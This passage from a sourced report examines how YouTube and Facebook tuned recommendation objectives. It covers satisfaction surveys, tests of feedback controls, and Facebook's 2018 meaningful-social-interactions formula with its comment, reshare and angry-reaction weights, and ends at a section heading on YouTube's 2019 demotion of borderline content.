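Sources give different dates for YouTube's move to satisfaction. According to Stray's 2020 study, YouTube began its surveys in 2015. In *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019), a YouTube spokeswoman said the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Reuters reported that in January 2017 YouTube introduced a feature that used survey answers to predict and promote satisfying videos.

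These dates probably mark separate steps. YouTube could have collected ratings in 2015, developed a way to use them in 2016, and launched the feature in early 2017. McFadden told Reuters that the company's prediction tool had matured by 2016. YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours a day in October 2016, three months before the feature launched. None of the engineers connects the launch to the goal, but a change that might have slowed watch time would have been easier to approve once the company had met its target.

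Reuters wrote in November 2017 that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time, and recommendations by then accounted for 70 percent of that time, up from 40 percent in early 2014. A company can have this goal and still include predicted survey responses in its ranking score. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform may "maximize" something: the goals of the whole company or a team, the long-run results by which it judges a team's work, the short tests it uses to approve changes, and the ranking score itself. YouTube's ranking score included satisfaction by 2017, but Reuters was describing the company's overall goal.

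The change reached the higher levels later, if at all. Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that YouTube had introduced two new internal metrics during the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on the site, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said the two metrics also affected search results, advertising and payments to creators. But YouTube had not yet decided how to measure quality, and it would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

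"Quality watch time" may be an early version of what Goodrow called valued watchtime in 2021, although neither source links the two terms. The motives for it were broader than McFadden's worry about wasted evenings. Advertisers had begun a boycott in March 2017 over the videos that their ads appeared beside. Bergen and Shaw present the new metrics as a response to a series of scandals and to criticism that the site was addictive and socially corrosive.

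YouTube's recent statements describe satisfaction as part of the objective without ranking it against watch time. In an interview summarized in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025*, Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said that YouTube wanted to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". He named likes, dislikes and survey responses as signals of satisfaction. According to the same summary, click-through rate and watch time remain important. In February 2026 Goodrow told the Los Angeles jury that YouTube was not designed to maximize time. Neither man said how much weight the survey carries, so outsiders can't tell whether it is now central to the system or a modest adjustment.

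### What surveys miss

Satisfaction surveys measure what viewers like, so they are a poor defence against misleading videos that viewers enjoy. Goodrow conceded this to Reuters in 2017, saying that YouTube would love the surveys to push down videos claiming that nobody had landed on the moon, but that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things". If a user rated a moon-hoax video among the best of the week, the system would recommend it more widely. Guillaume Chaslot, a former member of the recommendations team who had become a critic of it, told Reuters that users were not asking YouTube to optimize for truth.

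Devoted audiences make this worse. Stanford University researcher Becca Lewis gave Bergen and Shaw the example of Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Likes and survey answers both come from people who chose to watch the video, and the people such a channel attacks are unlikely to be among them. Since 2019, YouTube has dealt with this separately by demoting borderline content even when its viewers are satisfied.

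The problem does not seem to be universal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test from 2020 in which Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent over 15 days. One possible reason is that a post in a feed reaches many people who didn't go looking for it, some of whom will say it wasted their time, whereas a moon-hoax video gets its ratings mostly from people who clicked on it.

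Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found that asking people whether a post angered them gave different results from asking whether it would anger others. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion.

Because few users answer surveys, platforms use models to predict the answers. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual survey responses. At that correlation, a straight-line prediction accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers. Weak predictions can still be useful across billions of recommendations, but they will often be wrong about a particular person and video. Several platforms also found that the same model worked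 better for some subjects than for others, such as cats and politics.

Surveys have an advantage over likes and clicks because the platform decides whom to ask. A small group of very active users can dominate likes, and organized groups can manipulate them, while any viewing can be selected in a random sample. But Bergen and Shaw write that viewers sometimes coordinate campaigns of negative survey responses as well as dislikes. In December 2018, viewers disliked YouTube's own year-in-review video en masse to protest its policies toward creators.

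Reuters noted that YouTube does not release recommendation or satisfaction data for individual videos, so outsiders cannot compare the ratings of moon-hoax videos with those of ordinary ones.

### Testing the feedback buttons

Without waiting for a survey, YouTube viewers can show that they dislike a recommendation by clicking "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", disliking the video, or deleting it from their watch history. These clicks are an obvious way for the company to learn what people say they want, and researchers have tested how far the recommender responds to them.

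Mozilla's 2022 study is the larger of the two main tests. It used data on about 568 million recommended videos from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, which Mozilla had randomly assigned to that volunteer. "Don't recommend channel" did best at keeping similar videos away, according to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024). Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and interviewed some of them. They generally found YouTube's controls ineffective and said getting results took sustained effort.

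Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test with simulated users. Each one watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or criticism of religion, by which point the topic had spread across its homepage. It then used one method to try to remove the topic over 40 steps. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average.

The two studies found different buttons most effective, but they measured different things. Mozilla's volunteers used the button on whatever they disliked and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have kept watching videos similar to the ones they rejected. Liu and colleagues' simulated users spent the second phase only trying to remove one topic, more persistently than most people would. The 88 percent figure is better read as what the button can do when used this way than as a typical user's result.

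It also applies only to the homepage. None of the methods significantly reduced unwanted videos in the list beside the player, the part of YouTube that Zhao and colleagues describe. Watching the 40 videos had not changed that list much either, so its recommendations may depend more on the current video than on the viewer's history.

In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, Liu and colleagues found that 44 percent had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Most of those who knew of it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

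Most platforms at the 2024 workshop also said that only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Default settings make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35 percent left the counts hidden when Meta had turned it on for them.

Rare clicks can still improve ranking if a model learns from them. In 2022, Facebook found that a model trained partly on clicks on the small X in a post's corner raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3 percent and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent.

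### Surveys on other platforms

Other platforms also used surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used models that predict survey answers. Facebook has asked people whether a post was worth their time or inspirational, and since 2022 it has asked whether they want more or fewer posts like it. For a time it also predicted which posts people would call bad for the world. Instagram asks whether a short video was entertaining or funny.

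Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has described the platform's aim as maximizing "unregretted user-seconds". The phrase reflects the same worry as McFadden's, that time spent is not necessarily time well spent. But the best-known weights in X's published code reward predicted replies, reposts and likes, none of which measures whether a user regretted the time. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people state. They trace the mismatch between the feed and those stated values to tensions within engagement itself.

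### Ranking by what people say they want

The most direct test of the idea behind these surveys comes from outside the companies. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked whether Twitter's algorithm chose the tweets that people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

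Milli and colleagues found that users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. Users liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's selection was also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 in each case, and its political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, even though they liked its political selection less.

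The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and -1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and partisan than Twitter's and contained less hostility between political groups.

The feed was calmer mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to object much less to hostility when it is directed at their opponents than when it is directed at them. A survey of satisfied readers won't reveal harm to other people, which is the same weakness Goodrow admitted. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more content from their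 own side. A platform can therefore correct for the bias, but only by adding a judgment that its users did not make.

Unlike a real survey-based recommender, the experiment's third feed used people's actual answers about every tweet. A platform has to predict those answers, and its predictions may have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. But a platform can choose from thousands of posts, while the third feed had only about twenty to draw on. Twitter's algorithm had picked half of those, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose. The researchers had also not committed to this comparison in advance, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Above all, nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have spent less time on it or stopped coming back.

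### Short-term losses and long-term retention

Companies care about that last question most, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the best public evidence on it. They define retention as people's active choice to use the platform, measured, for example, by daily users or sessions. They drafted 20 propositions about ranking before a workshop where 18 participants spent eight hours revising them and looking for agreement. They then searched public sources and leaked documents for support. Several of them worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, and they say they believe these signals have unrealized potential.

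Experiments with chronological feeds help to explain why platforms have added surveys to engagement predictions instead of replacing those predictions. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. These experiments also removed other parts of the ranking system, so they don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions.

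The case for accepting a short-term loss rests mainly on two examples. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users using fewer of its quality signals, such as those that push down clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed. After two years, they were less active. The quality signals had therefore reduced activity at first but increased it later.

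YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos also reduced watch time at first but later increased it. Goodrow put the gain at 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for only a week or two. A company that relied only on such a test would have rejected YouTube's demotion and removed Facebook's quality signals, without seeing the later results that supported both.

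But both examples are about the company demoting material that it had itself classed as poor, not about surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, while others did not. Cunningham and colleagues say they know of "no clear public evidence" on the point.

It is also uncertain whether better ratings for individual posts mean that users are happier overall. Two platforms had asked people how satisfied they were with the product as a whole, but most ranking changes were too small to change the answers detectably. Broad measures such as well-being were even harder to change. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works." It said that it is possible to reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but quite difficult to make people's lives better in general.

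### Field experiments in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since published some of the missing evidence, which is encouraging but limited. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts survey answers about Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks a random share of users to rate how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale of one to five. It groups the answers into two classes and trains a small model to predict them, using the main ranking system's existing predictions as inputs. Meta then modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest in the ranking and demotes those with low predicted interest.

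When Meta's older rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3 percent of the time. The new model was right 63.2 percent of the time. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure, and it doesn't say how long the test lasted.

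Satisfaction and engagement both rose in Meta's experiment, so the company did not have to choose between them. That is good news for users, but it makes the experiment weak evidence that Meta would accept lower engagement for their sake. The survey question helps explain the result, because it measured relevance more than regret. A person can find that a video matches their interests perfectly and still regret watching an hour of such videos. Meta also said openly that it wanted people to return to the app more often.

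Two experiments on short-video platforms found the same pattern. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that training a ranking model on questionnaire answers increased reported satisfaction, watch time and time spent in the app. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for reducing bias in satisfaction data. Adding this method to the questionnaire-based model produced further gains in watch time, likes and retention, some of them very small. Each test lasted seven days. YouTube's tabloid demotion still looked like a loss after three weeks, so a week is too short to show whether the gains will last.

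Pinterest, where users save images and links called Pins, ran a longer experiment with a different substitute for satisfaction. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system that favoured Pins people were likely to save and later revisit. The system did not use surveys, but returning to something days later is better evidence of its value than a passing click. Workshop participants had likewise found that deliberate actions such as bookmarking predicted retention better than casual ones. In a test from late April to late June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved Pins that people had come back to rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. The gain was larger for visits within a week than for visits on the same day, as one would expect if the system was finding things that people still wanted later.

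## 2018 to 2020: Facebook adopts meaningful social interactions and then revises the formula

In January 2018 Facebook went further than YouTube had with its surveys and gave its News Feed a new main goal, meaningful social interactions (MSI). It measured MSI as a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Posts now ranked higher when they got people to respond to one another. By the end of the year, Facebook's own researchers had noticed that quarrels were very effective at producing these responses.

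Outsiders know the details because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes many of them. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, said that most are posts and comment threads from the company's internal social network, often by people who had no part in the decision they were discussing. The names are blacked out, so readers can't easily tell who was involved in a decision and who wasn't. Launch notes and accounts of meetings with Mark Zuckerberg deserve more trust than passing remarks.

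### Why Facebook wanted more conversation

Facebook publicly justified the change with research on passive scrolling. In December 2017, two of its researchers reviewed the evidence in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than those who posted or talked to friends on it. In a study Facebook ran with a Carnegie Mellon researcher, people who exchanged more messages and comments said they felt less lonely and depressed, particularly when they were in touch with close friends.

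The evidence supports a narrower change than the one Facebook made. The benefits came from one-to-one contact within a person's own network, not from broadcasting status updates. Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, so not every click is healthy activity. None of the studies they described covered arguments with strangers under news stories, which the new formula would also count.

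Facebook was also facing criticism. On the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg told investors that 2017 had been a hard year, and he mentioned interference by foreign states, false and polarizing news, and debate about the usefulness of social media. In *Facebook edits feeds to bring less news, more sharing*, Ortutay (2018) connected the January announcement to criticism that social media can leave people depressed and isolated.

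Facebook said much less about its own engagement numbers. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Original posts, such as a paragraph and photo about a dog's death, had been declining for years despite Facebook's attempts to stop the decline. Staff feared that people would eventually leave the platform. One data scientist said in 2020 that the teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professionally produced material was part of the problem.

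The falling numbers probably explain the timing. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on the same documents, writes that Facebook chose MSI as the News Feed's goal in November 2017 and had a working formula by 21 December. That speed fits worry about the numbers better than a response to a decade of psychology research. The concern for well-being may still have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

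### How the points worked

Metz gives the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz list the same values for likes, reactions, reshares and comments, but list 30 for an RSVP.

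Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the two people. Metz reports a multiplier of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The total for a post was therefore:

MSI = sum over all interactions of (points × closeness multiplier)

Suppose that interactions between friends count in full. The posts and counts below are invented.

| | Post A, a friend's new puppy | Post B, a page's complaint about cyclists |
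|---|---|---|
| Likes | 120 | 20 |
| Reactions | 20 "love" | 30 "angry" |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 |
| Significant comments | 4 | 40 |
| Points before the multiplier | 340 | 1,420 |
| Multiplier | 1 (friends) | 0.3 (strangers) |
| MSI | 340 | 426 |

Post B scores higher although it has fewer interactions, few likes and the full discount for strangers. Its 40 comments supply 360 of its 426 points. The formula doesn't distinguish kind comments from cruel ones, so an insult such as "You are a complete idiot" is long enough to count as a significant comment.

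Facebook measured its success by counting interactions after they happened, as the table does, but it had to predict them to order a feed. A model that had learned which pages start arguments could therefore rank those pages' next posts highly before anyone had commented on them.

To ground the weights in research, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Yet the weights for type ranged from 1 to 30, while the multipliers for relationship that Metz reports reduced a score by a factor of about three at most. A long comment between strangers was still worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. A plain reshare counted as much as five likes, although many users said they placed little value on having their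 posts reshared because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

This may be because the other main source for the weights was a set of experiments in which Facebook had given some posts slightly more likes or comments. Facebook used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights thus partly reflected how well an interaction encouraged people to keep posting, which was the problem Facebook wanted to solve, rather than how meaningful the interaction was.

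Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that Facebook's note on the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst thought that a change this large needed "thousands of different ways of testing". A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests before the launch, and that MSI was no "sea change" because the News Feed already used likes, comments and shares. The News Feed did already use those signals, but the new formula also set a goal for managers.

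### What the 50 million hours measured

When Zuckerberg announced the change on 11 January 2018, he said he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. On 31 January the company reported that time spent had fallen by about 5 percent, or 50 million hours a day, the drop that Stray later cited. Many readers linked the two statements. Fortune (2018), for instance, attributed the drop to the News Feed changes.

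The fall in time spent dates from the last quarter of 2017, before the January formula took effect, and Facebook (2018) linked it in its results to showing "fewer viral videos". An NPR report carried by WGBH said that the number did not reflect the News Feed change. The two were easy to confuse because Zuckerberg described them one after the other on the earnings call, as parts of the same effort.

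Fifty million hours comes to about two minutes for each of 1.4 billion daily users. If that was 5 percent of the total, people were spending around a billion hours a day on Facebook, or about 43 minutes per daily user.

The business results for the same quarter were strong:

| Fourth quarter of 2017 | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.97 billion | up 47% on a year earlier |
| Daily users worldwide | 1.40 billion | up 14% on a year earlier |
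| Daily users in the US and Canada | 184 million | down 700,000 on the previous quarter |

The fall in daily users in the US and Canada was the first in the company's history, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. David Wehner, the chief financial officer, said that changes to improve quality had contributed to it. Worldwide, daily users still rose from 1.37 billion in the previous quarter. WGBH noted that Facebook's shares fell 4 percent on the news about time spent.

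Revenue could grow while time spent fell because the average price of an ad rose 43 percent year over year, while the number of ads shown rose only 4 percent. Zuckerberg also argued that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than passive time, since people who come across a viral video will skip it when an ad appears. But year-over-year revenue growth of 47 percent would hide almost any loss from a change made during the final quarter, so these results can't show whether the video changes reduced revenue.

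There is also some doubt about whether Facebook's changes caused the loss of 50 million hours. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) noted that measurements by Nielsen and Comscore, two audience-research firms, already showed Americans spending less time on the site. Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, suggested that Facebook might have announced its changes in response to that decline. Facebook presented the 5 percent figure as its estimate of the changes' effect but did not publish its method.

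### Gains for Facebook, losses for publishers

Internal tests give a better idea of how the January formula itself affected Facebook, and it seems to have done the company very little harm. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, but comments declined more slowly and, for the most part, more people used Facebook each day. Staff looking back in November 2019 judged MSI "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018. According to Metz, those metrics included social interactions, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds.

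The two accounts differ on time spent on Facebook, but they may be describing different things, because people also spend time there outside the News Feed, such as when watching videos. Neither gives the size of the effect. Both show gains in daily users, however, so the sacrifice Zuckerberg announced was at most a loss of time spent, in exchange for gains in measures the company cared about more.

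Publishers lost much more. On the day of the announcement, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, had warned them in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that space in the feed was limited, so more posts from friends and family meant fewer from publishers and businesses. According to Comscore, traffic in the first half of 2018 was down from the previous six months by 12 percent at ABC News, 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at Topix, a site known for its local forums. These figures cover traffic from all sources, and the declines may have had other causes too, but Topix's former chief executive said that Facebook had been its main source of visitors.

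Facebook corrected the formula within months where it hurt the company. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India. They could offset the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more videos, and by the end of September Facebook was using a "more balanced strategy" in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. These corrections brought back some of the video that Facebook had said people were watching too passively.

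### Rewarding arguments

Mosseri had also told publishers that pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments would lose the most reach, while posts that started conversations would do better. One of his examples of a post worth promoting was a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". He ruled out "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting, but a sufficiently provocative article can draw comments without asking for them.

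In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had gotten worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. His example was the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories were struggling, and Peretti said his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

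Peretti's claim is weak evidence on its own, because he had lost traffic and wanted it back. But in November a Facebook researcher checked the pattern and found that people clicked links to BuzzFeed more when the posts containing them attracted more negative comments. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The analysis shows only a correlation, and stories that make people angry might have attracted clicks under the old ranking too. The researcher was more concerned with the incentive, and warned that some publishers would do what was profitable even if it harmed their audience.

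Political parties described the same incentive to Facebook's researchers, who reported on it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

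A party has a motive to blame an algorithm for its own attacks, and nobody appears to have counted the Polish party's posts independently. But the parties were admitting to conduct that made them look bad, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts. Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital-security firm, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate rose by 43 percent in 15 months. This is weak evidence about MSI because the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, which would have raised tempers under any formula.

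The data scientists on Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, put much of the blame on reshares. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts, which MSI weighted heavily. They also found benefits, since material shared by close connections was more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the rewards for comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. So the closeness multipliers seem to have been a sound idea, and the problem seems to have been the points given for comments and reshares.

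Facebook's researchers had said that the formula was having "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", because some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media. This is surely right, but it does not answer the researchers' smaller claim. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, came closer to answering it. He said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and limit the abuse.

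### Why halving a score did not work

The integrity team's standard tool was demotion, often by cutting a post's score in half. In January 2018, Zuckerberg told investors that demoting false news typically reduced an article's traffic by 80 percent.

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post investigation, report that a Facebook data scientist discovered the missing ceiling on scores in 2019. Take 300 as the score of an ordinary post, and compare two harmful ones, one of them at the billion-point extreme:

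| | Score before | Score after halving | Position against an ordinary post (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly popular harmful post | 400 | 200 | falls below it |
| Extremely popular harmful post | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | still more than 1.6 million times higher |

Halving a harmful post's score moves it below an ordinary post only if it started with fewer than 600 points. The billion-point post would need 22 halvings, or seven cuts of 90 percent. Capping scores at 500 would have worked much better, because a single halving would then have dropped the same post to 250.

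Zuckerberg's 80 percent figure and the data scientist's discovery can both be true, because a penalty can work on the typical article but fail on the few with extremely high scores, which do the most to spread a falsehood. One employee called it a "scary thought" that civic demotions were "not working".

Merrill and Oremus do not explain how any post reached a score of a billion, but some of the weights were extreme. Facebook wanted more people to stream live video, so it gave it a weight of up to 600. Staff said this had contributed to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. The company lowered the limit to 60 only as an emergency measure after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

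### From five likes to zero

Facebook's clearest correction to the formula involved the angry reaction. The company had added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in 2016. From 2017 it counted each of these reactions as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort and so signals a stronger response. It told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions only "a little more than likes".

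A staff member asked early on whether the extra weight would fill feeds with controversial posts, and perhaps let in more spam and clickbait. People also used the angry face to show that they disliked something, as Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to do, but Facebook's system would respond by showing them similar posts. Reactions also had different meanings in different countries. An employee wrote in December 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

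Merrill and Oremus trace the weights through four stages:

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook had evidence against the angry reaction well before the last change. In 2019 data scientists found it "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. By July employees were circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several emojis to that of a like or to zero. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at 4 because they were safer. One employee called the proposal an easy fix compared with trying to identify toxic comments. At the last minute the company decided not to apply the change worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution" had won, meaning that Facebook preferred not to treat some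 emotions as better than others. Other employees had pointed out that anger can be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

In 2020 further research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This gave Facebook a reason to stop counting the reaction in its formula without judging anyone's politics. In July 2020 the team also asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", and chose 0.

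After the final cut, which came fourteen months after the July 2019 proposal, Facebook's data scientists found that users were seeing less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Activity on Facebook did not change, so the delay had not protected it.

This is among the better evidence that changing the weights reduced a specific harm, but Merrill and Oremus give no figures for the reductions, and no outsider has confirmed them. Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each, so the change to the angry face's weight may not explain all of the reductions.

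The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Post had exaggerated the importance of anger, because people used "love" at least 25 times as often. That ratio is correct for a typical week in 2020, when users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, the angry clicks would have supplied less than 2 percent of the points from these three buttons. But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on particular kinds of post. A signal that is tiny across the whole platform can therefore still determine whether a false story about vaccines ranks above a photo of a garden.

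The correction was also narrow. Under the 2018 formula, removing every angry reaction from the post about cyclists lowers its score by only 45 points, to 381. That is still above the puppy post's 340, because most of the cyclist post's points came from comments. Facebook also made other repairs. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal notes on a plan to stop counting bullying, engagement bait and excessive commenting toward MSI, but an ordinary heated argument fits none of those categories.

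### The boost for long chains of reshares

Facebook's formula also had a part that staff called "downstream MSI". It ranked a post higher for a person if the system predicted that, after that person shared it, people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again.

Facebook has not published the calculation, but a simple version would be:

score = points expected from this viewer + (chance that the viewer reshares × points expected further down the chain)

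Suppose a reshare of either of two posts would produce 100 points downstream. The first post is expected to produce 4 points from the viewer, who has a 1 percent chance of resharing it, so it scores 4 + 1 = 5. The second is expected to produce only 2 points from the viewer but has a 5 percent chance of being reshared, so it scores 2 + 5 = 7 and appears first. The formula was meant to help friends talk to each other, but here it favors the post the viewer would respond to less, because the viewer is more likely to reshare it.

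In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them. Early tests then showed that weakening downstream MSI for posts about civic matters or health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. It was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

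In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a proposal to extend the change. She then wrote to colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She reported that he was open to testing the idea, but wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition was nearly impossible to meet. MSI counted comments and reshares beneath a false or inflammatory post like any others, so a change that stopped such posts from spreading would lower MSI roughly in proportion to how well it worked. Zuckerberg was judging the fix for downstream MSI by the same measure that was under suspicion. Facebook had handled the angry reaction differently, by changing MSI itself so that points lost from angry clicks no longer counted as a loss.

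Haugen told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020", as Good Morning America reported. Her version is a little stronger than Stepanov's note, which leaves room for tests and records a decision about extending a change that Facebook had already made for two important subjects. The note is also a summary of what Zuckerberg said, not a transcript. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, rejected the broader accusation, saying the company had never "prioritized engagement over safety". Fortune (2021) quotes her denial but reports that Facebook often dropped safety work that conflicted with growth. Her denial is hard to reconcile with a rule that a safety measure could go ahead only if it did not materially reduce interactions.

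Facebook took emergency measures for the 2020 election and tested demoting posts that users considered bad for the world. By August 2021, it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

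## 2019: YouTube demotes borderline content

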